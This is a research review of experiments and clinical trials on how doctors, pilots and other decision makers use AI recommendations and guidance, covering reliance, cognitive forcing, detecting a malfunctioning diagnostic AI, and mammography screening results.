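Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, tested 35 medical staff from six US health systems, all trained to treat serious injuries. The participants listened to reports on 12 simulated patients and decided whether each one needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. Each report lasted about 90 seconds, and participants had 30 seconds after it ended to decide.

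In some cases, participants had no support. In others, a display collected the patient's vital signs and injuries as the report mentioned them and highlighted anything abnormal. Another version of the display added risk levels and recommendations at the end, and the researchers made a quarter of these recommendations wrong.

| Comparison | Odds ratio for a correct decision | 95% confidence interval |
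|---|---|---|
| Information alone, compared with no support | 1.26 | 0.79 to 1.98 |
| Information and recommendations, compared with no support | 1.80 | 1.21 to 2.70 |
| Information and recommendations, compared with information alone | 1.44 | 0.96 to 2.14 |

Participants did clearly better with information and recommendations than with no support, while information alone brought no clear improvement. The direct comparison between the two kinds of support leaves open whether recommendations added anything. The estimate for information alone is also less certain, because each person saw only three cases with information alone and six with recommendations.

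The timing of the answers gives another reason for doubt. In 134 of the 408 decisions with recommendations, people had moved on before the recommendation appeared. In the rest, people switched from a wrong answer to a right one only 15 times after seeing a correct recommendation. Yet final answers chosen before the recommendation appeared were right 64% of the time. With information alone, answers chosen in the same period were right 55% of the time, even though both displays had shown the same things up to that point. The 64% figure excludes wrong answers that people later corrected, but there were probably too few of these to explain the whole gap. Chance may explain some of it.

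Recommendations made some doctors reconsider. One emergency physician said disagreement was useful even when the AI was wrong, because it forced them to stop and think. Twelve participants said they ignored the recommendations. Neither form of support slowed decisions, which makes sense, since the information built up while people were listening anyway.

*Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024) also tested giving pilots help before they needed to decide. Thirty-two professional pilots in a flight simulator chose where to land in three situations: an engine failure, a passenger's heart attack and the closure of their destination airport. All of them had a table of nearby airports with weather, runway and fuel information. Eight had only the table. Another eight also got recommendations once the problem arose, and eight got guidance throughout the flight, with yellow and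 red highlights marking possible problems at each airport. The last eight had highlights during normal flight and recommendations in the emergency.

When Hamburg airport closed, the system recommended Hanover. It didn't know that other diverted planes were filling Hanover up. The researchers counted how many pilots chose Hanover without thinking about traffic:

| Support | Pilots who made this mistake |
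|---|---|
| Table only | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 |
| Highlights | 4 of 8 |
| Highlights, then recommendations | 3 of 8 |

Pilots who had the plain table, which contained no AI judgement, made the mistake least often, although two of them chose Berlin for reasons other than traffic. Only recommendations differed significantly from the table. The difference between highlights and recommendations was two pilots, which could easily be chance. The highlights also misled pilots by showing slightly wet runways at Berlin in red, which many found hard to ignore even though they considered the runways safe. Nearly all the pilots said that having the information in one place was the system's most useful feature.

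Guidance didn't slow the pilots down. In the heart attack scenario, pilots who had highlights first and recommendations later decided 82 seconds faster than those who had only recommendations, although the evidence for this difference is weak (*p* = 0.07). Many had already chosen Casablanca as their emergency destination, and the recommendation confirmed their plan. Pilots without that preparation had to check the recommendation first. Timing began when the emergency started, so these figures leave out the time pilots spent preparing. The benefit was smaller when the emergency interrupted their plans, as the engine failure did, or wasn't the kind they had prepared for.

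### When doctors improve on bad advice

The newest trial with professionals goes against much of the argument for guidance. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, studied treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors must decide how much fluid to give and whether to use drugs that raise blood pressure. Across the records of 6,928 patients, the AI's choices scored better than those of the treating doctors, but this advantage disappeared in some kinds of complex case, such as patients with abnormal results in many organ systems.

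The researchers then gave 228 US critical care physicians up to six complex cases, each with 14 to 16 possible treatments. Five sepsis experts had rated every treatment without seeing the AI's output. The table shows how often physicians chose a treatment with the top rating, and how often they would have done so by always following the advice.

| Advice | Chose a top-rated treatment | If they had always followed the advice |
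|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three treatments to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three treatments to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

A single recommendation led to significantly better decisions than a list of treatments to avoid, but not significantly better decisions than a list of treatments to consider. No form of advice led to significantly better or worse decisions than having no advice.

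Physicians who saw the recommendation did far better than they would have by following it, and they did not simply ignore it. When the recommendation was poor, 39% chose a neighbouring treatment, one step away from it, compared with 26% of unaided physicians. A neighbouring treatment might, for example, use the same amount of fluid but a different decision about blood pressure drugs. When the recommendation was good, the share who chose a neighbouring treatment fell from 49% to 21%. With poor recommendations, neighbouring treatments were much more likely to have a top rating than ones further away. Sivaraman and colleagues think a simple recommendation prompted physicians to reconsider the patient, while the lists used up their attention. Only seven participants commented that the AI had made them think harder, but five of them had seen single recommendations.

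The list of treatments to avoid could also do harm. When it wrongly included good treatments, the share of physicians who chose a listed treatment fell from 15.5% to 4.1%.

This is good evidence that less direct advice isn't automatically safer. It is less informative about guidance, because all three forms named treatments and none set out arguments for and against them. Lists of treatments to consider or avoid are still recommendations, either broad or negative. The cases were also all complex, so the results may not apply to routine ones, where the AI did better.

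### What people learn

A recommendation that improves one decision may not make a person better at later ones. Gajos and Mamykina (2022) studied this in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, using a nutrition quiz in which people chose which of two meals contained more fat, protein, fibre or carbohydrate. Each nutrition fact, such as avocados being high in fat, came up in three questions, which people answered first without help, then with help, and then without help again.

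The experiments measured improvement as a share of the improvement possible, so someone who goes from 50% right to 75% right scores 0.5. Each row of the table comes from a separate experiment with 221 to 268 people. The last column covers questions that the same people answered without AI, learning only whether they were right.

| AI help | Improvement with help | Improvement afterwards | Improvement afterwards without AI |
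|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Own answer first, then recommendation and explanation | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Explanation alone | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.14 |

All three kinds of help improved people's answers at the time, but only an explanation without a recommendation led to more learning than no AI. A replication with new participants found the same. Making people answer first, a form of cognitive forcing, didn't help them learn. People who got only an explanation had to work out which meal it favoured, and this effort probably helped them remember the explanation.

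Gajos and Mamykina compared each kind of help with no AI but didn't compare the kinds with each other, so the differences between kinds are less certain than the difference between each kind and no AI. Their AI was also always right. If an AI gave false explanations, people could learn those just as well, which would be worse than following a single bad recommendation. People who enjoy thinking hard learned more from explanations (0.39) than those who enjoy it less (0.26). The quiz tested memory within minutes, so it doesn't show whether the learning would last for years, as a doctor's skills must.

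Experienced clinicians may use guidance mainly to check their own judgement. Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?*, followed the development of a system that estimates an infant's risk of cerebral palsy, a movement disorder, from a three-minute video. Over 18 months, three clinicians in Norway tried it on nine infants. They saw each estimate only after deciding on further treatment.

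One clinician, slightly worried about an infant that the system rated at 1% risk, asked what in the video had led to the rating. The developers, who had expected clinicians to ask how the model worked, added a graph of the estimated risk in each five-second stretch so that clinicians could replay the relevant moments. The system rated another infant at 76% risk, while the clinicians saw little risk. A clinician wondered what they had missed, watched the video again and carried out another assessment of the infant's movements, on which the infant did poorly. The clinicians still saw no clear signs of cerebral palsy but decided to watch the child more closely.

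The system combined the two forms, since the overall percentage is close to a recommendation and the graph is guidance about where to look. The study recorded how clinicians used the system, not whether it made them more accurate, and nine infants would have been too few to tell. But these experts did use guidance to test their own view, which Kornowicz's participants mostly didn't do.

### Where the results conflict

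| | What guidance changed |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Better than recommendations in Le and colleagues; no significant difference in Benk and Miller, Kornowicz or Mastrianni and colleagues |
| Bias | Flags didn't pass on the AI's prejudice in Adam and colleagues; less agreement with wrong answers in Le and colleagues; no significant shift in threshold in Benk and Miller; too few pilots to tell in Zhang and colleagues |
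| Time | Slower in Benk and Miller and Kornowicz; no significant difference in Le and colleagues or Mastrianni and colleagues; no slower for the pilots in Zhang and colleagues |
| Learning | More than with no AI in Gajos and Mamykina, but not tested directly against recommendations |

The accuracy results probably conflict partly because the quality of the AI differed between experiments. Guidance did best where the AI was right half the time, and showed no clear advantage where the AI was right in 70% or 75% of cases. Withholding the AI's answer protects people from its mistakes, so it helps less when the AI makes fewer of them.

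The sepsis trial doesn't fit this pattern, since its AI gave poor advice and a direct recommendation still did no harm. Expertise may explain the difference. Critical care physicians knew enough to turn a poor plan into a better one, which people guessing house prices couldn't do. But biased recommendations swayed clinicians in the crisis hotline experiment about as much as non-clinicians. Judging whether a stranger will become violent may not draw on much of what clinicians know. They also had only two options, so they could accept or reject the advice but not adjust it.

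When people receive the guidance matters more than how much time they have. Guidance didn't slow down the trauma staff and pilots, who had little time but took it in while the situation was developing. The puzzle solvers were in no hurry, but they had to explore the evidence while deciding and took about 20 seconds longer. Software that writes arguments about an X-ray is more like the puzzle, because the doctor has to read the text while deciding. None of the experiments with professionals compared such written arguments with a recommendation.

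## Experiments on what people add to AI advice

To test for complementarity, researchers need to score people alone, the AI alone and the two together on the same kind of case.

### Comparing the pair with the better of the two

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) collected 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that reported scores for people alone, AI alone and the two together. These experiments gave 370 comparisons (effect sizes). In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. For most decision tasks, that output was a complete answer, so the results mainly concern recommendations.

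Because the experiments used different measures, Vaccaro and colleagues converted every result to Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 10 percentage points, a *g* of −0.23 means the combination scored 2.3 points lower.

| Comparison | *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Combination with people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
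| Combination with the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where people alone beat the AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI alone beat people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

On average, people did much better with AI than without it, but the better of the two working alone did better than the combination. The result depended heavily on whether the person or the AI was better at the task. In one set of experiments, people spotted fake hotel reviews 55% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they managed 69%. On a bird classification task, people scored 81% and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%.

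Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. The sepsis trial fits this idea, since critical care physicians' choices were far better than the advice they received. But in the hotel task, the override formula implies that fewer than half of people's overrides were right.

The standard slightly disadvantages the combination. If a person and an AI are equally good, one will usually score higher on a short test by luck, and the combination has to beat that higher score. This could explain some of the average loss, but probably not a loss as large as 0.54.

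Explanations and confidence levels made no significant difference, but the kind of task did. Combining people and AI lowered performance when people chose among fixed options (−0.27) and raised it when they created something, such as a text or an image (0.19), although the gain could be due to chance. Drafting a report with AI may therefore work better than choosing a diagnosis with it. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of a task to the person and the AI in advance, too few to show whether that works.

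The results varied enormously between experiments, so −0.23 doesn't predict what would happen in a particular hospital. The AI in these experiments was also much weaker than today's. That probably makes the finding worse for human decision makers, because AI alone beats people at more tasks as it improves. But newer systems can also discuss a case with a doctor, and experiments from before June 2023 give little idea of how much that helps.

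### Feedback and learning

People may do badly with AI in experiments because they have no chance to learn when the AI is reliable. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026; first posted in December 2025) reanalyzed the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis. The typical study gave people about 30 cases in a single session, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only ten of the 74 papers included conditions with such feedback.

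The table shows *g* for the combination against the better of the two, with the number of comparisons in brackets.

| | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All comparisons | 0.12 (98) | −0.17 (272) |
| Comparisons with AI explanations | 0.30 (24) | −0.31 (148) |

The evidence for feedback is tentative. Both figures in the feedback column have uncertainty ranges that include zero. No study gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so the studies with feedback may have had better results for another reason, such as an easier task. The pattern held when Berger and colleagues adjusted for the other factors in the meta-analysis one at a time, but ten studies are too few for a very thorough check.

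The figure of −0.31 for explanations without feedback is more reliable, and it is a reason for caution about guidance, because written arguments about a case resemble explanations and doctors often work without feedback. A hospital could provide some of this feedback by sending radiologists the results of later biopsies and operations.

### When the AI is far ahead

Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) presented MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents act as a panel of doctors who question a simulated patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis. A Korean news report, *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026), gives the results on 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The system was right on 83% of them, while generalist physicians were right on 36% with textbooks and web searches and 22% without them. On emergency department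 cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

The study compared AI alone with physicians working without AI, so it didn't test the two together. It also left out the specialists and teams who would normally handle such cases. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), the simulation did not measure patient outcomes, and a hospital study is planned.

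Still, the scores give an idea of how much a generalist could add. The AI misses 17 cases in 100. If a doctor could solve 36% of those and always knew when to overrule the AI, they would correct about six and raise the number of correct diagnoses to 89. A real doctor would probably correct fewer, because the cases the AI misses are likely to be hard for people too. They would also sometimes replace a right diagnosis with a wrong one.

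The gain also depends on whether the person and the AI fail on the same cases. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) treats this as the deciding condition for using a language model as a second reader. Suppose a doctor is wrong on 20 cases in 100 and the AI on 15. Picking the correct answer whenever either of them gives it would get 85 cases right if the doctor is also wrong on all 15 of the AI's errors, and 100 if they never fail on the same case. A hospital can't work out which situation it is in from the two accuracy rates alone.

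Some evidence suggests that people and AI make different kinds of mistakes. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* describes research, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, in which the AI did better when signs of disease were subtle and people did better on images with unusual features or unrelated marks. Doctors could therefore add something to the AI's advice, provided they can tell which kind of image they are looking at.

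### Right and wrong reliance

Researchers can test whether people correct an AI's errors by recording each person's answer before and after the advice. Each case then falls into one of four groups, depending on whether the first answer was right and whether the advice was right.

| First answer | AI's advice | Good outcome | Bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | The person keeps the answer | The person changes it to a wrong one |
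| Right | Wrong | The person keeps the answer | The person accepts the advice (overreliance) |
| Wrong | Right | The person accepts the advice | The person rejects the advice (underreliance) |
| Wrong | Wrong | The person finds the right answer | The person stays wrong |

In *Calibrating Reliance*, Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini used this method with more than 300 medical professionals, who read images such as knee scans, heart traces and videos of the bowel. The simulated AI was right about 80% of the time in most of the studies. When it disagreed with a clinician's first answer, the clinician switched only 28% of the time. Underreliance was a bigger problem than overreliance. Clinicians kept a right answer against wrong advice roughly five times as often as they gave it up, but they kept a wrong answer against right advice nearly twice as often as they corrected it.

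Cabitza and colleagues also report that 28% of decisions showed "appropriate reliance". When a clinician was right, received correct advice and kept their answer, the decision counted towards this figure only if the advice also raised their confidence. Most decisions could therefore be good even when the score is low.

Clinicians can respond very differently to different AIs. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* analysed 1,300 assessments of ear images. When doctors disagreed with the AI, they accepted its recommendation 79% of the time, and 96% of the answers they accepted were right. After seeing the AI's output, they corrected 384 errors and changed 46 right diagnoses to wrong ones. In 33 of those 46 cases, the AI had agreed with the doctor's right answer, so copying the AI can't explain those mistakes. Counting all 46 as overreliance would therefore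 have exaggerated it.

Following an AI that is nearly always right when it disagrees is sensible, even if it looks like blind trust.

### Heart sounds and a failing AI

An AI that works well at first can malfunction later, and hospitals often count on doctors to notice. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues tested whether they do in a trial published in November 2026, *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. They describe their 48 participants as physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students, 19 were residents and only 11 were experienced doctors.

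Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Schlicker and colleagues told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in testing, but had set its answers to be right on 90% of the first ten sounds, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the picture on the screen also came from a different recording than the sound.

On the first ten sounds, participants with AI were right 81% of the time, which was worse than the AI alone. As the AI deteriorated, they did better than the AI but worse than their own unassisted answers. On the last ten sounds, when the AI was always wrong, they were right 58% of the time and agreed with the AI on the other 42%. They would have made some of those mistakes without the AI.

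Only six of the 48 mentioned afterwards that the AI had got worse. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 18 said they had noticed a decline.

By the end, there were fairly strong signs that the AI was wrong. A doctor who is right on 75% of sounds when working alone, and whose errors are independent of the AI's, would disagree with an AI that is right 90% of the time on about three sounds in ten, and with one that is always wrong on seven or eight in ten. But participants seem to have blamed themselves. Those who answered before seeing the advice lost confidence in their first answers, although those answers were no less accurate, and this happened before their trust in the AI fell. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the 96% figure may have led participants to doubt their own judgement.

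A real system would rarely fail this quickly or completely, and a slower decline could be harder to notice. But a doctor in a clinic would also have the patient's symptoms and other tests to compare with the AI's answer, whereas the participants had only the recording, where on the chest it was made, and the patient's age group and sex.

### Physicians who saw the results

Participants in the heart-sound trial got no feedback on their answers. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, told physicians what happened to every patient, but most still didn't learn that the AI was wrong.

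In two experiments published in July 2026, a total of 223 physicians decided whether to give an experimental drug to each of 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. After each decision, they saw whether the patient recovered. An AI had labelled 30 of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as less sensitive, but the labels were meaningless. In the first experiment, 70% of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so it had no effect.

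| | "Highly sensitive" patients | "Less sensitive" patients | Correct judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working drug: patients treated | 89% | 56% | |
| Working drug: judged effectiveness, 0 to 100 | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 for both |
| Useless drug: patients treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Useless drug: judged effectiveness, 0 to 100 | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 for both |

With the working drug, the average physician left about 13 of the 30 "less sensitive" patients untreated. Treatment would have raised each of these patients' chances of recovery by 50 percentage points, which adds up to nearly seven lost recoveries per physician.

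The label also affected what the physicians could learn. They treated almost all the "highly sensitive" patients, so they saw only about three go without the working drug, too few to show how many would have recovered anyway. Their ratings for this group, 69.5 and 67.6, are close to the 70% of treated patients who recovered. Many physicians may have reported that recovery rate without subtracting the patients who would have recovered without treatment. People make this mistake without AI too, but here the label determined which patients it affected most.

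This AI described each patient and left the choice of treatment to the physician, so its output was closer to guidance than to a recommendation. The physicians still made the decisions that the false labels implied. Residents also sometimes followed wrong AI estimates of breast cancer risk in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*. Even when they had put an image in the right category themselves, they changed the patient's management to follow a wrong estimate in 19.4% of cases.

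The disease and the drug were both new to the physicians in Vinas and colleagues' experiments, and nobody told them how well the AI had been tested. So it was reasonable to trust the labels at first, as the researchers acknowledge. Specialists treating a familiar disease might question a label sooner. The researchers also recruited through an online survey platform and relied on participants' own statements that they were doctors.

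### When rejecting advice does more harm

*Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024) points to the opposite danger. In the study, 125 radiologists, other physicians and trainees looked for bleeding in 50 head scans. Each participant read every scan in three separate sessions, once without AI, once with the AI's answer, and once with the answer plus marks on the scan. The AI was right in 80% of cases, according to *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026), which covers the version of the study published in *The Lancet Digital Health*.

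Rejecting right advice reduced performance more than accepting wrong advice did. But an AI that is right on 40 scans and wrong on ten gives people four times as many chances to reject right advice as to accept wrong advice. Suppose a doctor rejects 10% of the right answers and accepts 30% of the wrong ones. The doctor then makes four errors by rejecting right answers and three by accepting wrong ones, despite being three times as likely to err when the AI is wrong as when it is right. The finding may therefore show only which kind of error reduces performance more in total with this AI, not that doctors are too suspicious of it.

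This imbalance grows as AI improves. If an AI is right on 49 of 50 scans, a doctor can accept wrong advice only once, so nearly all the harm from poor reliance would come from rejecting good advice. Training doctors only to be sceptical would then do more harm than good, unless accepting the rare wrong answer were much more serious than rejecting a right one.

Overreliance can still be severe. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a pretend AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%, and inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. The early run of correct suggestions probably contributed. The task might have too, since radiologists rate mammograms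 on a scale, while bleeding is either there or not.

Clinicians' stated trust in an AI is a poor guide to what they do with its advice. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, only two of 65 radiologists said they trusted the software when it conflicted with their first impression. But in *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, participants, most of them nurses, reported less trust in wrong recommendations and still accepted half of them.

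### Making people answer first

Cognitive forcing is the best-known remedy for overreliance on AI. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared three versions of it with ordinary AI explanations in an experiment with 199 people. One version made people record their own answer before seeing the AI's, another made them wait for the AI's answer, and a third showed the AI's answer only on request. Taken together, the three versions reduced overreliance compared with the explanations. People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more.

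The heart-sound trial tested the first version on doctors and medical students. Half classified each sound before seeing the AI's answer, and the other half saw the answer first. Answering first gave no overall benefit. On the last ten sounds, those who answered first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first.

That 12.5-point gap is less than twice its standard error, so it is weak evidence that answering first does harm. It is better evidence against a large benefit, because the 95% interval around the gap includes an improvement of at most about two points on those sounds.

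The two results don't necessarily conflict. Buçinca and colleagues used an everyday task about food and compared cognitive forcing with explanations, which can encourage people to accept an answer. The heart-sound trial compared cognitive forcing with showing the same recommendation earlier, with no explanation in either case. Making people think first may prevent them from copying an answer without examining the case, but it doesn't help someone who has examined the case, disagrees with the AI and believes the AI is right 96% of the time.

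Answering first could also make people too attached to their first answer. Cabitza and colleagues had people answer first in all their studies and found a lot of underreliance, but they had no group that saw the AI's answer first, so the order may not be the cause. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* cites a 2014 trial in which cognitive forcing failed to reduce diagnostic errors by medical students. The case for using the method in medical decisions is therefore much weaker than its popularity among designers suggests.

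### Giving advice only when it should help

Another approach is to withhold advice that a person doesn't need. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, Noti and Chen built a system that takes the person's own judgement into account and gives advice only when it is likely to improve the decision. In a large experiment, people made better decisions with selective advice than with advice on every case, and they responded better to the advice they got.

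Selective advice is attractive for expert work. If a cardiologist is better than the AI at judging one kind of murmur, withholding the AI's advice on those recordings ensures that it can't sway the cardiologist from a right answer. McLaughlin and Spiess's hiring game showed a similar benefit when its algorithm focused on applicants whom people found hard to judge.

But the system needs data on when people make mistakes, and a hospital may have few confirmed diagnoses for each doctor. Doctors may also take a lack of advice as agreement. And the method offers little protection if the system fails, because a system that misclassifies heart sounds is also likely to misidentify which doctors need its help.

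### Showing the evidence and the AI's record

Doctors are better able to check an AI's answer when they can see what it is based on. In the brain-scan study, marks on the scan reduced underreliance and improved performance, especially on harder cases with bleeding. Yesil reports that correct advice with marks multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 1.84 compared with no AI (95% confidence interval 1.49 to 2.28). For a reader who is right 80% of the time alone, that would raise accuracy to about 88%. This estimate covers only cases where the AI was right, so the overall benefit must be smaller if wrong advice did any harm.

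Explanations don't always help. In the *Nature Medicine* study, clinicians did best when they saw the AI's prediction without an explanation, and people relied on the AI more when they saw an explanation before forming their own view. In the earlier experiment on language models and citations, a supporting source made physicians more likely to accept a wrong answer.

One possible reason for the difference is that some evidence is easier for doctors to check. A mark on a scan shows a radiologist where to check for bleeding, while a paragraph or citation can make an answer sound convincing without giving the doctor a quick way to test it. If this explanation is right, guidance should refer to things the doctor can see or measure.

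Information about the AI's past performance can also help, if it is specific enough. In *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Wang, 2026), 272 participants saw an AI's performance presented in one of five ways. Stating its overall accuracy, the usual practice, did not improve decisions, but showing how it had done on similar past cases did, especially when the AI was confident but wrong. The 96% figure in the heart-sound trial was an overall accuracy, the kind of information that did not help in Wang's study. But a record of similar cases would also have reassured participants if it dated from before the AI broke down.

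*Warning people about the risk of AI error* tested general warnings in three experiments with invented diseases and tissue samples. The results suggest that such warnings make people less likely to adopt a biased AI's mistakes. With a very accurate AI, though, the same warning could lead people to reject more good advice.

### Looking for faults across many cases

Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers should share the job of finding faults, because they can follow thousands of cases while a doctor sees a few. They mention a tool that would track changes in how common a condition appears to be. In their own trial, however, the AI called six of the first ten sounds abnormal, then seven, six and five, even as its accuracy fell from 90% to zero. False alarms and missed murmurs almost cancelled out, so a hospital tracking the number of abnormal results would have seen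 nothing unusual.

Comparing the AI's answers with doctors' first answers would have been a much better way to detect a failing system, because disagreements would have risen sharply. Recording an answer before seeing the advice didn't make participants more accurate, but it could give a hospital the data for this comparison, if somebody collects those answers and has the authority to switch the system off.

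## Trials and records from hospitals and clinics

Breast screening has produced the largest trials of AI on real patients. In standard Swedish screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to this routine or to screening with AI. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, the AI gave each scan a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists would read it, and marked suspicious areas on the images. At least one radiologist still read every scan and made the decision.

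| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers detected at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers that appeared after a normal screening | 82 | 93 |

The AI also cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%. The share detected is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the number found either then or in about the next two years. The figures imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, which fits the 29% increase Lund University reports.

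Screening with AI found about 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared later. Some of this gap may be chance, but most of the extra cancers would probably have stayed hidden for more than two years or never caused harm. Early detection may save the life of a woman with a slow-growing cancer, but it also leads to unnecessary treatment when the cancer is harmless. The cancers that appeared later looked less dangerous in the AI group, where 38 were large tumours, compared with 48 in the other group. This suggests that at least some of the early detection was useful.

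The researchers aimed to show that AI would not increase these later cancers by more than 20%. The uncertainty range ran from 35% fewer to 18% more, so AI met that standard, but the trial didn't prove that AI reduces these cancers.

### Alerts after the radiologist's own reading

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) followed about 462,000 women at 12 screening sites in Germany. The software, Vara MG, tags the least suspicious scans as "normal" in the radiologist's list before the radiologist opens them. The tag is a recommendation, but it can influence the first reading. For the most suspicious scans, the software shows no alert until the radiologist has read the images. If the radiologist judges them normal, an alert marks the suspicious area, and the radiologist can change the answer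 or keep it.

At least one radiologist used the software for 260,739 of the women. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts in this group and changed their answer after 1,077 of them. As a result, 541 women came back for more tests, and 204 of them (38%) had cancer, compared with 14.5% of all the women recalled in this group. It will take two or three years of follow-up to find out how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were right.

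The alerts were a form of cognitive forcing, but no group saw them before reading, so the study can't show that the timing helped.

The "normal" tags may have made radiologists less careful. They spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged scans and 30 seconds on scans with neither a tag nor an alert. They found 13 cancers per 100,000 tagged scans when reading with the software, compared with 23 per 100,000 scans that the software also classed as normal but that were read without it. However, these rates come from only 20 and 25 cancers, and radiologists chose which scans to read with the software, so the two sets of scans may have differed in other ways.

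Human readers also recalled 1,905 women with tagged scans to find those 20 cancers, or about 94 women without cancer for each one with it. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if the software had cleared all the tagged scans by itself, cancer detection would have been 16.7% higher than without AI, instead of 17.6%, and recalls would have been 15% lower, instead of 2.5%. This is a serious argument for automating the easiest part of screening, although the calculation may underestimate what a radiologist would find by reading those scans slowly.

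The 17.6% gain depends on a statistical correction. Some radiologists read the tagged scans in the new software, then switched to their old program for the rest, partly because the new one lacked a useful zoom feature. This left the AI group with fewer cancers to find. The uncorrected detection rates were 6.4 per 1,000 women with AI and 6.0 without. After the researchers adjusted for the AI's tag and for which radiologists read the scan, the rates were 6.7 and 5.7. Several checks supported the correction, but random assignment would have made it unnecessary.

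More than half of the gain in detection in Germany came from abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts, some of which never become dangerous. The increase in invasive cancers detected could be due to chance. In the Swedish trial, AI improved the detection of invasive cancers but not of these abnormal cells.

### A language model that checks clinicians' notes

At Penda Health's clinics in Nairobi, Kenya, most patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship and often work without a doctor to consult. In 2024 Penda gave them a tool called AI Consult, which commented on a patient's record when the clinician clicked a button. Clinicians used it in 46.8% of 78,366 consultations, according to *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* reports that they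 often skipped it when a case looked familiar. This limits the tool's ability to catch errors, because clinicians don't ask for help with mistakes they haven't noticed.

Penda therefore rebuilt the tool to run automatically. Whenever a clinician finishes a part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the list of medicines, OpenAI's GPT-4o checks it and returns a colour, a reason and an action to consider. Green appears as a tick, and yellow as a bell that the clinician can open or ignore. Red opens a window that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. AI Consult thus makes recommendations, but it responds to the clinician's own work and gives reasons. The clinician can always leave the plan unchanged.

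*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports on a study of nearly 40,000 visits at 15 clinics. Penda gave the tool to 57 clinicians, chosen at random, while 49 worked without it. A panel of 108 physicians then checked a sample of 5,666 visit records for errors without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The error rates below are approximations calculated from the reductions the paper reports for the main seven weeks.

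| Type of error | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult | Relative reduction (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical history and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% (22% to 41%) |
| Choice of tests | 35% | 31% | 10% (1% to 19%) |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% (7% to 24%) |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% (7% to 18%) |

These are large gains for a tool that adds a few seconds to each step. But the physicians judged only the written record, so a clinician who writes down more symptoms after a prompt will look more thorough even if the patient receives the same care. The physicians also often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error. OpenAI, whose model the tool used, paid for the study, selected the physicians and took part in the analysis.

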